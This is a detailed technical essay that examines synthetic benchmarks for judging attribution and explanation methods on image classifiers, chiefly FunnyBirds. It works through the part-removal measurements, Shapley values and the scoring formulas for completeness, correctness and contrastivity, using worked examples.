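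CLEVR-XAI has 10,000 images, with 39,761 simple questions about a single object and 100,000 complex ones. Arras and colleagues trained a network on the ordinary CLEVR data, and it answered 98.2% of the simple questions correctly. They computed attribution maps for its answers and measured what share of the total relevance fell on the target object. For simple questions, with the best settings for each method, the average share was 85% for layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes the output score backwards through the network. It was 71% for Integrated Gradients, which adds up gradients along a path from a baseline image to the real one, and 49% for the plain gradient. With a black baseline image, Integrated Gradients reached 27%.

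The method assumes that the network uses the object in the question. Arras and colleagues tested this by tuning and scoring the attribution methods only on questions about colour, since an object's colour is visible only on the object. They found that the scores of the three best methods rose by no more than 0.02, and took this as confirmation that the network focuses on the target object for the other questions too. The argument is somewhat circular, because it uses attribution maps to justify the standard for judging them. Rendering the scene again with the object in another colour would have tested the network directly.

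What counts as relevant is also less clear for complex questions. To count the objects to the left of a grey cube, a network needs the cube and the objects on its left, but it may also have to check that nothing else is there. Arras and colleagues provide three alternative masks based on the question, from narrow to broad, because relevance has no unique definition. CLEVR-XAI is therefore best suited to testing whether an explanation points to the right object, and can't be used to measure how much each part of that object contributed.

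In *Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance*, Yang and Kim (2019) controlled an object's importance through the training labels. For their dataset, BAM, they cut objects such as dogs and backpacks out of photographs and pasted them into photographs of scenes such as bedrooms and bamboo forests. The dataset has 1,000 images for each pairing of ten kinds of object with ten kinds of scene, or 100,000 in total. They trained two classifiers on the same images, one to name the object and the other to name the scene. Removing an object is easy because the original photograph of the scene still exists.

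Without the objects, the object classifier's accuracy fell from 91.1% to 9.7%, about what guessing would achieve, while the scene classifier's rose slightly, from 94.0% to 95.5%. An explanation method should therefore assign more relevance to a pasted dog when explaining the object classifier than when explaining the scene classifier. If it highlights the dog equally for both, at least one of the explanations is misleading.

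Yang and Kim also tried to vary the dog's importance in steps. They trained ten scene classifiers and pasted dogs into all the images of one scene class for the first classifier, two for the second, and so on up to all ten. The more classes contain dogs, the less a dog helps identify the scene. They then removed the dogs from images of bamboo forests, which had always contained dogs in training. They report that accuracy generally fell less when more classes had dogs, but the effect seems to disappear abruptly rather than shrink gradually. Accuracy fell by 14 to 21 percentage points when up to six classes had dogs, and hardly changed when seven or more did. BAM thus works well for comparing a classifier that relies on an object with one that doesn't, but less well for finer differences. It ranks classifiers by how important an object is to them, but doesn't measure the importance of each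 part of the object.

### Testing whether people notice a bias

A faithful explanation can still fail to help the person reading it, and photographs make this difficult to study. People who know about horses, for instance, may suspect from prior knowledge, rather than from the explanation, that a horse classifier relies on riding equipment. Schuessler, Weiß and Sixt (2021), in *TWO4TWO*, therefore invented two animals that nobody has prior beliefs about, called Peaky and Stretchy. Each consists of eight blocks, four in a row as a spine and four as arms. Peaky's arms sit further inwards than Stretchy's.

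The experimenter sets the colours of the animal and the background, the shape of the blocks, the bend of the spine, and the animal's position and rotation. Any of these can be made into a bias, for example by making Peaky blue more often than Stretchy. The two animals' arm positions overlap slightly, so a classifier can't always tell them apart by the arms alone and is more accurate if it also uses the bias.

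To find out how visible such biases are, Schuessler and colleagues trained a classifier on images with a colour bias and a rotation bias and recruited 30 people. The participants saw only a grid of images sorted by the classifier's score, without attribution maps. Among them, 83% recognised that the classifier used the arms, 43% noticed the colour bias and 47% noticed the rotation bias. These figures give later studies a baseline, though a fairly uncertain one with only 30 participants. People given a useful explanation method should find the biases more often. Two4Two can therefore help show whether people learn what a classifier uses, which is a separate question from whether the explanation is correct.

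### Attributes that vary by degree

Some attributes, such as roundness, can be changed but not removed from an object as a beak can. *FunnyNodules* (Gallée, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) introduces a dataset for attributes of this kind. Its greyscale images show abstract shapes loosely based on lung nodules, small growths that radiologists assess for signs of cancer. Five attributes vary on a scale from 1 to 5: roundness, spikes on the outline, sharpness of the edge, size and brightness. The sixth, an internal structure, is either present or absent. A known rule uses the attributes to set each image's label, a class from 1 to 5, so researchers can compare a network's responses with that rule.

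Part of the rule makes the effect of one attribute depend on another. In a nodule without internal structure, an oval shape adds 2 to the score behind the class and a round shape subtracts 2. In a nodule with internal structure, it is the other way round. To test a network, Gallée and colleagues change one attribute while keeping the others and the random seed fixed, and then average the change in the predicted class:

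Δ(a) = average of f(x with a at its maximum) − f(x with a at its minimum).

For one network, a vision transformer called HierViT, increasing the spikes from 1 to 5 raised the predicted class by 1.63 on average, compared with 1.4 under the rule. The network learned the direction of the effect but somewhat overestimated its size.

The five networks Gallée and colleagues tested generally followed the rule for most attributes, but not for roundness. The networks responded correctly to roundness when the internal structure was absent, but failed to learn the reversal when it was present. All five still scored between 95% and 100% accuracy with 1,800 training images. The researchers counted a prediction as correct if it was off by no more than one class, which can hide many errors, and they had not optimised the networks for the task. Even so, the result clearly shows that a network can score well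 without having learned the rule behind the labels.

They also propose a Trust Index, which compares how well a network predicts the class (P) with how well it predicts the attributes on average (A):

TI = P − A/P.

The index is meant to be near zero when the two accuracies are balanced, positive when the network predicts the class without having learned the attributes properly, and negative when it has learned the attributes but not how they determine the class. However, balanced accuracies can also give a negative index. If both are 0.8, for example, the index is 0.8 − 1 = −0.2. With 100 training images, ResNet-50 had an index of −0.225 and a class accuracy of 0.828, which implies an attribute accuracy of about 0.87, so the imbalance was small. The concept bottleneck model also had an attribute accuracy of about 0.87, but its class accuracy was only 0.478, so its index of −1.341 reflects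 a large gap. With 1,800 images, its class accuracy rose to 0.952 and the gap nearly closed.

Because the program draws every nodule, it can mark the region that belongs to each attribute, such as the spikes or the edge. HierViT's attention maps mostly followed the outline of the nodule and matched these regions poorly, though Gallée and colleagues judged this from examples and did not measure it. They don't claim that the results transfer to real scans, since the shapes are not medically valid nodules. FunnyNodules is suited to testing whether a network has learned how the degree of an attribute affects the label, including when that effect depends on something else in the image.

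## Measuring the influence of each part

The measured influence of part p in image x is the fall in the target logit when the renderer draws the bird again without that part:

f(x) − f(x without p).

Hesse and colleagues calculate the drop in the target logit for each of the five parts, using six images per bird: one of the complete bird and five with a single part removed. The table shows invented numbers for one bird, whose target logit is 12 when it is complete.

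| Part removed | Logit without it | Measured influence | Share of 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beak | 8.0 | 4.0 | 33% |
| Wings | 9.5 | 2.5 | 21% |
| Tail | 10.5 | 1.5 | 12.5% |
| Feet | 11.6 | 0.4 | 3.3% |
| Eyes | 11.9 | 0.1 | 0.8% |

In this image, the classifier relies most on the beak and hardly at all on the eyes. The order could be different for the same bird from another viewpoint. The five drops add up to 8.5. They need not add up to 12, because the body and background stay in every image and the parts may provide overlapping evidence. A drop can also be negative. If the feet looked more typical of another species, removing them might raise the true species' logit.

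Each run of the classifier produces all fifty logits, so the same six images also give every part's influence on the other 49 species.

### Deciding which drops are negligible

Almost any change to an image shifts the logits a little, so deciding which parts don't matter requires a cut-off. Hesse and colleagues apply the same 5% rule to parts as to background objects, which gives a cut-off of 0.6 for the bird above. By this rule, the beak, wings and tail are important and the feet and eyes are unimportant.

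The rule has the same weakness here, because adding a constant to every logit can change which parts count as important. If the constant is 10, the probability of species c becomes

exp(f_c + 10) / Σₖ exp(f_k + 10) = exp(f_c) / Σₖ exp(f_k),

because the factor exp(10) cancels. But a drop of 0.6 that was 6% of a target logit of 10 is now only 3% of 20, so the part is no longer important. The rule also breaks down near zero. With a target logit of 0.2, a drop of just 0.01 would be enough to make a part important, even if the classifier were certain of the species because all the other logits were far below zero.

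*Inference Dynamics* (Wang and Lu, 2026) measures the influence of backgrounds and accompanying objects with the same subtraction, but uses a fixed cut-off of 0.5 logits. This rule is unaffected by adding a constant to every logit, but it is affected by doubling every logit, because that doubles the drops. The 5% rule would give the same result after doubling. The fixed cut-off still seems the better choice, because doubling the logits makes the classifier more confident, while adding a constant doesn't change its predictions. For the invented bird, both rules give the same list.

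Any cut-off is somewhat arbitrary. Wang and Lu found that 62.8% of their candidate cues passed a cut-off of 0.25, 51.4% passed 0.5, 43.1% passed 0.75 and 35.7% passed 1.0. The share falls steadily, with no obvious gap between cues that matter and cues that don't. Reporting the drops themselves is more informative for most purposes.

The drops can also have this problem, because the constant added to every logit could differ between images. If removing the beak lowered all fifty logits by 4, the beak's measured influence would be 4.0 even though no probability changed. Training does little to encourage such a shift. The gradient of the loss for each logit is the species' predicted probability minus the share that the label assigns to it. Both sum to 1 over the fifty species, so the gradients sum to zero and don't push the average logit up or down. An experimenter can check for the problem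 without running the network again by subtracting the average of the fifty logits from the target logit in each image before comparing images.

### Parts that the classifier could do without

A part can have a large measured influence even when the classifier doesn't need it to identify the species. This is usually the case in FunnyBirds, because so few of the 2,592 possible part combinations occur that a bird with one part missing rarely matches more than one species.

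How rarely follows from the number of variants of each part. These percentages are a calculation from the part counts, not a result from the paper. For any species, 8 other possible birds differ only in the tail. The species remains identifiable without its tail if none of those 8 is among the other 49 species. If the 49 are a random draw from the remaining 2,591 combinations, the probability of this is

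(2,542/2,591) × (2,541/2,590) × … × (2,535/2,584) ≈ 0.86.

The same calculation gives about 91% without the wings, 94% without the beak or without the feet, and 96% without the eyes. On average, 43 of the 50 species can be identified without the tail and 48 without the eyes. The actual species are only one draw, so the true counts may differ by a few.

An ideal classifier would give each of those 43 species a probability of 1 with or without the tail, but a real network's logits can still change a good deal when the tail is removed. If the other 49 logits for the invented bird are all 0, a target logit of 12 gives the true species a probability of 99.97%. Removing the beak, by far the most influential of the five parts, lowers the logit to 8 but the probability only to 98.4%.

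The drop in the logit therefore reflects how this network spreads its evidence over the parts, and we can't infer from it how much a part reveals about the species. A second network could assign 2.5 to the beak and 4.0 to the wings and make almost the same predictions, both for complete birds and for birds with one part missing. The measurement is useful because we can't work out these differences from the dataset or the network's accuracy.

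In exceptional cases, the dataset does force a network to rely on a particular part. Species 10 and 24, for example, differ only in their wings, so any network that classifies both well must rely on the wings.

Removing some pairs of parts has a much larger effect than removing others. By the same calculation, the species remains identifiable in about 81% of cases without the eyes and beak, but in only about 36% without the tail and wings.

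### Removing parts together

Redundancy causes a more serious problem when either of two parts is enough for the network, as with the beak and tail in the earlier classifier. Suppose the target logit is 10 if at least one of them is present and 2 if neither is. Removing just one leaves the logit at 10, so each has a measured influence of 0, even though removing both lowers the logit by 8. If removing the feet lowered the logit by 0.1, the feet would rank above both the beak and the tail.

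To find the missing 8 points, we have to remove the parts together and then decide how to divide their combined effect among them. The Shapley value is the best-known rule for this. To compute it, we start with a bare body and attach the parts one at a time, recording how much each one raises the logit. These increases depend on the order, so we repeat the process for every possible order. A part's Shapley value is its average increase over all the orders.

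In the example, the beak and tail can be added in two orders. Whichever comes first raises the logit from 2 to 10, and the other then adds nothing. Each part therefore contributes 4 on average, and the two averages add up to the whole difference of 8.

For more parts, write v(S) for the target logit when only the parts in set S are attached. With n parts, the Shapley value of part p is

φ(p) = Σ w(S) · [v(S with p) − v(S)], where w(S) = |S|! · (n − 1 − |S|)! / n!

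The sum runs over every set S of the other parts, including the empty set, and w(S) is the fraction of orders in which exactly the parts in S come before p. With five parts, each part has 16 such sets. The measured influence is the comparison in which S contains all four other parts, and its weight is 1/5. The other 15 comparisons, which single removals leave out, have a total weight of 4/5.

Shapley values also lose information about how a classifier combines parts. The three invented classifiers below combine the beak and tail in different ways but have the same Shapley values.

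| How the parts combine | Neither | Beak only | Tail only | Both | Single removals | Shapley values |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either is enough | 2 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 0 and 0 | 4 and 4 |
| Each adds its own evidence | 2 | 6 | 6 | 10 | 4 and 4 | 4 and 4 |
| Both are necessary | 2 | 2 | 2 | 10 | 8 and 8 | 4 and 4 |

Single removals distinguish these classifiers, but someone who saw only the two zeros in the first row couldn't tell whether the parts were interchangeable or irrelevant. This can be determined from the four logits in each row. Their interaction, v(both) − v(beak) − v(tail) + v(neither), is −8 when either part is enough, 0 when the parts' effects add up, and 8 when both parts are necessary.

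Five parts have only 2⁵ = 32 combinations, so an experimenter can render all of them and calculate the Shapley values and interactions exactly. For the 500 test images, this means 16,000 renders instead of 3,000. Wang and Lu timed ResNet-50 at 3.8 milliseconds per image on a high-end graphics processor. At that rate, classifying 16,000 images would take about a minute, not counting the rendering. The explanation method RISE would need about ten hours for the 500 test images, based on Hesse and colleagues' estimate for their larger test set.

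The classifier's training also covered all 32 combinations of parts, because Hesse and colleagues randomly removed parts from the birds in the training images. If every number of missing parts was equally likely, even the rarest combinations each appeared in about 400 images. A bird without its tail and wings is therefore no more unusual for the classifier than a bird without its tail.

Testing every combination of removed parts is rarely possible with photographs. In their later benchmark on ImageNet, Hesse and colleagues remove square patches and again measure the drop in the target logit. With 16 patches there are 65,536 combinations per image, and with 64 patches there are far too many to run. They also prepare the network for only one missing patch at a time, so an image with several missing patches would be out-of-distribution.

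### The case for removing one part at a time

Hesse and colleagues defend their simplified model, which treats each part's influence separately, by noting that earlier single-deletion tests are implicitly based on the same assumption. They also note that most explanation methods, such as attribution maps, give each feature its own score, and conclude that it does not yet make sense to evaluate explanations beyond individual parts. In the later benchmark, they add that there is no single correct level of simplicity for the approximation.

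Attribution maps score features one by one, which is a good reason to reduce each part to one number, but that number could be a Shapley value instead of the effect of removing the part alone. If either the beak or the tail is enough for the classification, an attribution map that gives them 4 points each is a reasonable description of the classifier. But a test based on single removals would compare those scores with 0 and 0, because removing only one of the two parts has no effect.

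Some explanation methods are closer to the Shapley approach by construction. Integrated Gradients scores, for example, have to add up to the difference between the logits of the real image and the baseline image. If the baseline removes all the evidence, the scores for the beak and tail must add up to the 8 points, so they can't both be zero. If the scores then agree poorly with the effects of single removals, they may misrepresent the network, or they may just divide the credit differently.

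Single removals have advantages that the paper doesn't rely on. Each one corresponds to a situation that could occur, such as a branch hiding the tail of an otherwise visible bird. The tail's Shapley value is harder to interpret because it also depends on the effect of adding a tail to a body with no beak, eyes, feet or wings, a comparison that has a weight of 1/5. For questions about nearly complete birds, the single removal is the more relevant measurement.

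The claim that no approximation is uniquely correct therefore seems right, but it is a weak reason to use only one on FunnyBirds, where the 32 renders provide both measurements for every test image. The choice between them doesn't affect a test that compares rankings, unless they put the parts in different orders. If the orders differ, an explanation's score depends partly on a decision about how to treat redundant parts, and readers of the result would need to know that.

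### Removing a cue inside the network

All of these measurements change the image and leave the network's internal calculations alone. An alternative is to give the network the complete image and alter those calculations partway through. Wang and Lu compared the two approaches on ResNet-50 and ViT-B/16, mainly using composite photographs in which the surroundings usually match the class. In Waterbirds, 95% of the training images show waterbirds on water and landbirds on land. In UrbanCars, the background and an accompanying object each match the type of car 95% of the time. Wang and Lu removed these background and object cues, not parts of the bird or car.

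For each image they made a second version without the cue, ran the network on both and saved the internal values after each layer. Most of these values belong to a position in the image. At a chosen layer, Wang and Lu took the values at the cue's positions in the original run, replaced them with those from the cue-free run, and let the network finish. They then calculated

W = (drop in the logit after the internal replacement) / (drop after removing the cue from the image).

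For the invented bird, suppose that replacing the values at the beak's positions in an early layer lowers the logit from 12 to 8.2. Removing the beak from the image lowers it by 4.0, almost the same amount, so W is 3.8/4.0 = 0.95. If the same replacement in a late layer lowers the logit only to 11.6, W is 0.1, because most of the beak's influence has spread to other positions by that layer.

Wang and Lu define lock-in as W staying at or below 0.2 for three layers in a row. Lock-in occurred for 86% to 93% of the cues, depending on the dataset and network, and typically began 57% to 66% of the way through the network. Replacing a wider region delayed lock-in but did not prevent it. Replacing random regions of the same size did not produce the same pattern, so the result isn't just a side effect of disturbing the network.

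Some lock-in is inevitable in ViT-B/16. This type of vision transformer computes its prediction from an extra token that belongs to no patch, and Wang and Lu never replace that token. Replacing the patch tokens after the last layer can't affect the output, so W must be zero there. The interesting result for this network is how early the influence spreads. ResNet-50 has no such token and averages the last grid of values before computing the logits, so W at that stage is the share of the cue's effect that arrives through the cue's own positions. A value below 0.2 means that more than four fifths of the effect arrives through other positions.

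Re-rendering a bird without its beak leaves none of the beak's influence behind, because the network processes the new image from the beginning and never receives the beak. When Wang and Lu say that classifiers keep using visual cues after the cues are removed, they mean cues replaced inside the network. They judge this internal replacement against the drop from removing the cue in the image. Their results are a reason to remove parts at the input, since an intervention at the beak's position in a late layer would miss most of its influence. The results also suggest caution with attribution maps, which may highlight a position that no longer controls the output.

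One comparison in the paper gives weak evidence that the internal correction removes more of a cue's influence than removing the cue from the image does. Wang and Lu trained a module that reconstructs the cue-free values before lock-in begins, and measured how far the resulting predictions were from the cue-free ones. On a scale where 1 is the distance of the original predictions, the distance on Waterbirds was 0.14 with their method and 0.36 with the cue removed from the image. But the cue-free predictions also come from images without the cue, so the second distance should be 0 if both used the same edited images. The edited images most likely differed, for example in the background that replaced the original.

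Wang and Lu usually replaced a background with one of the opposite type, such as water with land. This is a swap, unlike the removal of bird parts, so the drop includes the effect of any evidence the new background provides for the wrong class. When they chose the replacement independently of the class, the cues locked in at similar depths, with a rank correlation of 0.79 between the two versions. It is unknown how early a beak would lock in, although they found that small, localised cues were more likely to lock in before the first usable layer.

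Their work on UrbanCars is also relevant to redundancy. When they corrected for the background alone, the distance between the predictions and those made without the accompanying object rose slightly, from 1.00 to 1.05 on the same scale. Wang and Lu take this as a sign that weakening one cue can increase the network's reliance on the other. The evidence is indirect, because the correction may have increased the distance for other reasons. A more direct test is to measure the object's influence with and without the original background. The 32 renders of a FunnyBirds image allow this comparison for every pair of parts. In the classifier for which either the beak or the tail is enough, the beak's influence is 0 when the tail is present and 8 when the tail is removed.

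## Scoring an explanation against the measurements

Part removal gives one drop in the logit for each of the bird's five parts, but an explanation may be a heat map, a black-and-white mask or a set of image patches. To compare them, Hesse and colleagues convert every explanation into a common form with two interface functions. One gives each part a score, and the other lists the parts that are important according to the explanation. Four of their six tests use the list, and two use the scores.

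The table shows the example bird's measured drops next to made-up attribution map scores for each part. The scores add up to 100, so each is also a percentage of the total.

| Part | Measured drop | Rank by drop | Explanation's score | Rank by score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beak | 4.0 | 1 | 25 | 2 |
| Wings | 2.5 | 2 | 30 | 1 |
| Tail | 1.5 | 3 | 20 | 3 |
| Feet | 0.4 | 4 | 10 | 5 |
| Eyes | 0.1 | 5 | 15 | 4 |

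A part goes on the list if its score is more than t percent of the total. By the 5% rule, only the beak, wings and tail matter to this classifier. The list contains exactly those three parts when t is 16%, but it also includes the eyes when t is 12% and leaves out the tail when t is 22%.

### From an explanation to part scores

For an attribution map, Hesse and colleagues widen each part's mask with a 5-by-5-pixel square to include the part's edges, then add up the values of all the pixels inside. The widening adds two pixels on every side, which affects small parts the most. An eye of 10 by 10 pixels would grow by 96%, while a wing of 60 by 40 pixels would grow by 17%. Some of the pixels added around the eye would belong to the body or the beak.

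Adding up the values also favours large parts. If each of the eye's 100 pixels has a value of 2 and each of the wing's 2,400 pixels has a value of 0.2, the wing gets the higher sum (480 against 200), although the eye's average is ten times as high. The sum makes sense for Integrated Gradients because its pixel values add up to a difference between two logits, so a part's sum is its share of that difference. For maps without this property, there is less reason to use the sum instead of the average.

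Negative values make the list ambiguous. The documentation of the evaluation code, *FunnyBirds Framework* (Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth, 2023), includes sample part scores of −0.040 for the eyes, −1.25 for the beak, −0.504 for the feet, −0.501 for the wings and 0.3185 for the tail, which add up to about −1.98. Suppose the rest of the map is zero and t is 1%. Only the tail scores above 1% of the total, which is about −0.02. But if we divide each score by the total, every part except the tail has a share above 1%. Both calculations fit the rule as the paper words it.

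For LIME, Hesse and colleagues use a binary map, in which each pixel is either important or unimportant. A part goes on the list if t percent of its pixels are important. They treat LIME's part scores as undefined, but only because they use the binary map. LIME estimates a contribution for each image region before the result is converted to a binary map, so one could also calculate part scores from those estimates.

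Scoring a ProtoPNet explanation requires more decisions. Each match between an image region and a prototype has a similarity score, and a weight connects the prototype to a class. Hesse and colleagues draw a box around each matching region and assign each pixel inside it the similarity times the weight. They sum these values over the class's prototypes to get the part scores. A part goes on the list if t percent of its pixels lie inside the boxes.

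*Revisiting FunnyBirds evaluation framework for prototypical parts networks* argues that the boxes are only a rough approximation of ProtoPNet's similarity maps, which show how closely each position matches a prototype. In one example, a box covers almost the whole bird and gives the eyes a score of 333, while the similarity map gives them 0. In another image, the rank correlation between the part scores and the measured drops is −0.3 with boxes and 0.5 with similarity maps. The network and the drops are the same in both cases, so the difference comes entirely from how the explanation is converted into part scores.

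The threshold t is a share of the map's total relevance for an attribution map, but a share of the part's own area for LIME and the ProtoPNet boxes. Using the same t for all of them would therefore not make the comparison fair.

### Testing the list of important parts

A few parts are often enough to identify a species. Because every species has a known combination of parts, Hesse and colleagues can work out its smallest sufficient part sets, those that would no longer identify the species if any part were missing. A network with almost perfect accuracy must use at least one sufficient part set, so a complete explanation should include one. The **controlled synthetic data check** measures how much of such a set is on the list. If E is the list and S₁, S₂ and so on are the species' sufficient part sets, the score for an image is

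the largest value of |E ∩ Sᵢ| / |Sᵢ|,

where the bars stand for the number of parts in a set. The final score is the average over all correctly classified images.

Suppose the example bird has two sufficient part sets, {wings, tail} and {beak, wings, feet}. With t at 16%, the list includes the wings and the tail, so the score is 1. With t at 22%, the list includes only the wings and the beak. These cover half of the first set and two thirds of the second, so the score is 2/3.

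A high score shows that the listed parts are enough, or nearly enough, to identify the species, but not that the network used them. If the network relied on the beak, wings and feet, an explanation that listed only the wings and tail would still score 1. The check therefore partly measures agreement with the dataset's design, even though it excludes misclassified images.

Adding parts to the list can never lower this score. For one bird in *Revisiting FunnyBirds evaluation framework for prototypical parts networks*, the only sufficient part set is the tail and wings. With the ProtoPNet boxes, the list contains all five parts at every threshold shown, from 1% to 50%, and gets a perfect score. With similarity maps and a threshold of 1% or 10%, the list contains the feet and wings and scores 0.5. The paper describes the shorter list as more reliable, although it omits the tail.

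The **preservation check** uses the network itself. The renderer removes every part that is not on the list, and the experimenter checks whether the network still predicts the same species:

PC = share of images for which the prediction for x with only the parts in E equals the prediction for x.

For the example bird with t at 16%, the new image shows the beak, wings and tail on the body. If the network predicts the same species, the image counts as a success. A high score shows that the listed parts are usually enough for this network.

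Listing every part is the simplest way to get a perfect score, because the image then stays the same. *On the Limits of Sufficient Explanations* (2026) proves this in general for tests that delete everything outside the explanation. An explanation that includes too little can also pass. Deleting nodes from a graph without cycles never creates a cycle, so a single node passes as a sufficient explanation of why the graph has no cycles. On FunnyBirds, an empty list would pass in about 2% of images, because the network has to predict some species even for a bare body, and that prediction is occasionally correct. A list that fits two species equally well would pass about half the time.

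The **deletion check** removes the listed parts instead, and counts a success if the prediction changes:

DC = share of images for which the prediction for x without the parts in E differs from the prediction for x.

A high score shows that the parts left off the list are usually not enough to keep the prediction. Listing all five parts would again score about 98%, because the classifier would keep its prediction from the bare body only by chance. Listing the wings and tail for every bird would also score fairly well, because the classifier identifies the species from the remaining parts in only about 36% of cases.

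A correct list can fail this check. If we remove the example bird's beak, wings and tail, only the feet and eyes remain. With four types of feet and three types of eyes, about four other species would share that combination on average. If the network's prediction were random among the compatible species, it would match the original prediction roughly a quarter of the time, and the correct list would fail the check on those images.

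Since long lists do well on all three tests, Hesse and colleagues added a fourth, **distractibility**, to penalise them. They remove each bird part and background object in turn and use the 5% rule to find the set U of things that don't matter to the network. Then

D = 1 − the average of |E ∩ U| / |U|.

Suppose the example image has four background objects, none of which matters. U then has six members: those four objects, the feet and the eyes. With t at 12%, the list wrongly includes the eyes, so the score is 1 − 1/6 = 0.83. With t at 16%, the score is 1. A high score shows that the list contains few irrelevant things, but an empty list also scores 1. The penalty for wrongly listing the eyes also depends on the number of irrelevant background objects. With 18 of them, it would fall from 0.17 to 0.05.

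Distractibility can also conflict with the other tests when parts are redundant. If either the beak or the tail is enough for the network, removing just one has no effect, so both belong to U and listing them lowers the distractibility score. But if the list omits both, the preservation check fails because the image then contains neither part. Listing only one passes that check and lowers distractibility less than listing both, but it still lowers it, so no list can do perfectly on both tests.

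Hesse and colleagues combine the four results into a completeness score:

completeness = ½ · [(CSDC + PC + DC)/3 + D],

where CSDC is the controlled synthetic data check. The next table shows what three uninformative lists would score if every test image had two irrelevant parts and four irrelevant background objects, like the example. These are calculations, not measured results.

| What the explanation lists | CSDC | PC | DC | D | Completeness |
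|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every part and background object | 1 | 1 | 0.98 | 0 | 0.50 |
| Nothing | 0 | 0.02 | 0 | 1 | 0.50 |
| All five parts but no background objects | 1 | 1 | 0.98 | 0.67 | 0.83 |

A completeness score of 0.5 therefore does not show that an explanation is good. The third row is a bigger problem, because a program that outlines the bird would score 0.83 without any information about the classifier. Completeness scores should be compared with the score for this outline as a baseline.

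### Testing the part scores

**Single deletion** compares the order of the explanation's part scores with the order of the measured drops. Hesse and colleagues calculate the rank correlation ρ for each image and rescale the average to run from 0 to 1:

SD = ½ + ½ · average ρ.

For five parts without ties, ρ = 1 − Σd²/20, where d is the difference between a part's two ranks. The example explanation swaps the ranks of the beak and the wings, and those of the feet and the eyes. These four parts are each one rank off, so Σd² is 4 and ρ is 0.8. The single-deletion score is ½ + ½ · 0.8 = 0.9.

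Because of the rescaling, a random order scores 0.5 on average, and a score below 0.5 means that the explanation tends to reverse the order. A single image is weak evidence because eight of the 120 possible orders of five parts score at least 0.9 for any bird. A random order would therefore do as well as the example about once in 15 tries. Over 500 images, random orders would usually average between 0.48 and 0.52, so an average of 0.55 would be clearly better than random.

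A high rank correlation shows that the explanation usually puts the parts in about the right order, but not that the sizes of its scores are right. If the example explanation gave the wings 96 and the other parts 1.3, 1.2, 0.9 and 0.6 in the same order as before, the correlation would still be 0.9. Myana, Jha and Wu (2026), in *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution*, make the same point about three tests that rank pixels. These tests are insensitive to the size of the values and to any noise that leaves the ranking unchanged. Rank correlation also treats all neighbouring ranks alike. Swapping the feet and eyes lowers the example explanation's correlation as much as swapping the beak and wings, although the feet and eyes differ by only 0.3 logits and the beak and wings by 1.5.

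An explanation could also beat 0.5 without using the network. A map with the same value at every pixel gives larger parts higher sums. If the body hides the tail, both the tail's visible area and its measured drop are close to zero, so the map ranks the tail correctly. A fixed order could also beat 0.5, for example one that always puts the tail and wings first because they have the most variants and usually narrow down the species most. Both are easy to test and are stricter baselines than a random order, though how well they would do depends on the network.

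**Target sensitivity** tests whether the explanation changes appropriately when the experimenter asks about a different species. For each image, Hesse and colleagues choose two other species that each share exactly two parts with the bird, with no overlap between the two pairs. Suppose species A has the bird's beak and tail, and species B has its wings and feet. The explanation for A should give the beak and tail more relevance than the explanation for B does, and the explanation for B should give the wings and feet more relevance than the explanation for A does. Each correct comparison earns half a point:

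TS for one image = ½ · [beak + tail for A > beak + tail for B] + ½ · [wings + feet for B > wings + feet for A],

where a bracket is 1 if the statement inside it is true and 0 otherwise.

Random part scores would get each comparison right half the time, so the chance level is again 0.5. A high score shows that the explanation changes with the class in the right direction, but the change can be tiny. An explanation that puts 99% of its relevance on the background would still score 1 if the remaining 1% shifted the right way. A method that looked up each species' parts in the dataset and never examined the network would also score 1.

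To ensure that the network distinguishes the two pairs, Hesse and colleagues use only images in which removing the beak and tail lowers A's logit more than removing the wings and feet does, and the reverse holds for B. This doesn't guarantee that a faithful explanation gets a full score. Suppose removing the beak and tail lowers A's logit by 5 and B's by 1, and removing the wings and feet lowers A's by 4 and B's by 2. The image qualifies, but scores that matched these drops would fail the second comparison, because the wings and feet would score lower for B than for A. Such cases are probably rare, since A has different wings and feet and its logit should not depend on them much.

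### The summary score

Hesse and colleagues divide the tests into three dimensions. Completeness covers the four tests of the list, correctness is the single-deletion score, and contrastivity is the target-sensitivity score. The summary score is the average of the three:

summary = (completeness + correctness + contrastivity)/3.

This gives the tests different weights. Single deletion and target sensitivity each make up a third of the summary score, distractibility a sixth, and the other three tests one eighteenth each, so a gain of 0.1 in single deletion raises the summary six times as much as the same gain in the preservation check. The weights follow from how the paper groups the tests, and the paper gives no reason for them.

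The summary score also depends on what happens when a test doesn't apply. Attention rollout combines the attention in all layers of a vision transformer into one map, which is the same for every species. Hesse and colleagues state that they cannot compute target sensitivity for it, but their results table contains a 0, which they include in the average. With a completeness of 0.81 and a correctness of 0.76, rollout gets

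(0.81 + 0.76 + 0)/3 = 0.52.

The mean of rollout's two defined dimensions is about 0.79. Its order of the parts agrees well with the measured drops, but a reader who saw only the score of 0.52 might think it hardly better than noise, because an explanation without any information could score about 0.5 in all three dimensions. LIME has two undefined dimensions, which lower its score to about 0.3.

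The zero for rollout has some justification. When two maps are identical, neither is greater than the other, so both comparisons in the formula fail and the score is 0. Rollout is also limited because it can't explain one species separately from another. But random maps can't do this either, and they would score 0.5. Giving rollout 0.5 would raise its summary to 0.69. Since the summary can be 0.52, 0.69 or 0.79 depending on the convention, it is best to report the two defined dimensions and mark the third as undefined.

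Hesse and colleagues doubt that a single score is enough to compare methods properly, and they say they aim to find strengths and weaknesses more than to rank methods. Several recent users report the dimensions separately. *ProtoQuant* lists accuracy, background independence and the three dimensions, and *ConEx* (Elisha, Barkan and colleagues, 2026) gives three scores without a summary score.

The names of the dimensions can still cause confusion. Elisha and colleagues describe correctness as a test of whether an explanation covers only important parts, but that description fits distractibility better than it fits the original single-deletion test. *Revisiting FunnyBirds evaluation framework for prototypical parts networks* describes completeness as the average of four tests. This would halve the weight of distractibility, so an explanation that listed everything would get about 0.75 instead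 of 0.50.

### Choosing the threshold on the test images

The four tests in the list need a threshold t, and Hesse and colleagues choose the value that best balances distractibility against the other three. Their code tries 80 thresholds and prints the best one in the same run as the scores. In the documentation's example, the best threshold for Input×Gradient (the gradient multiplied by the pixel values) on ResNet-50 is about 1.6%. This is consistent with 80 evenly spaced thresholds from 1% to 50%, of which it would be the second lowest.

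The test images thus help set the threshold and then determine the score. This inflates the score, though probably not by much, since the procedure fits only one number to 500 images. Setting the threshold this way also means that completeness scores should rarely fall below 0.5, because even for a useless explanation, a threshold high enough to empty the list earns about 0.5.

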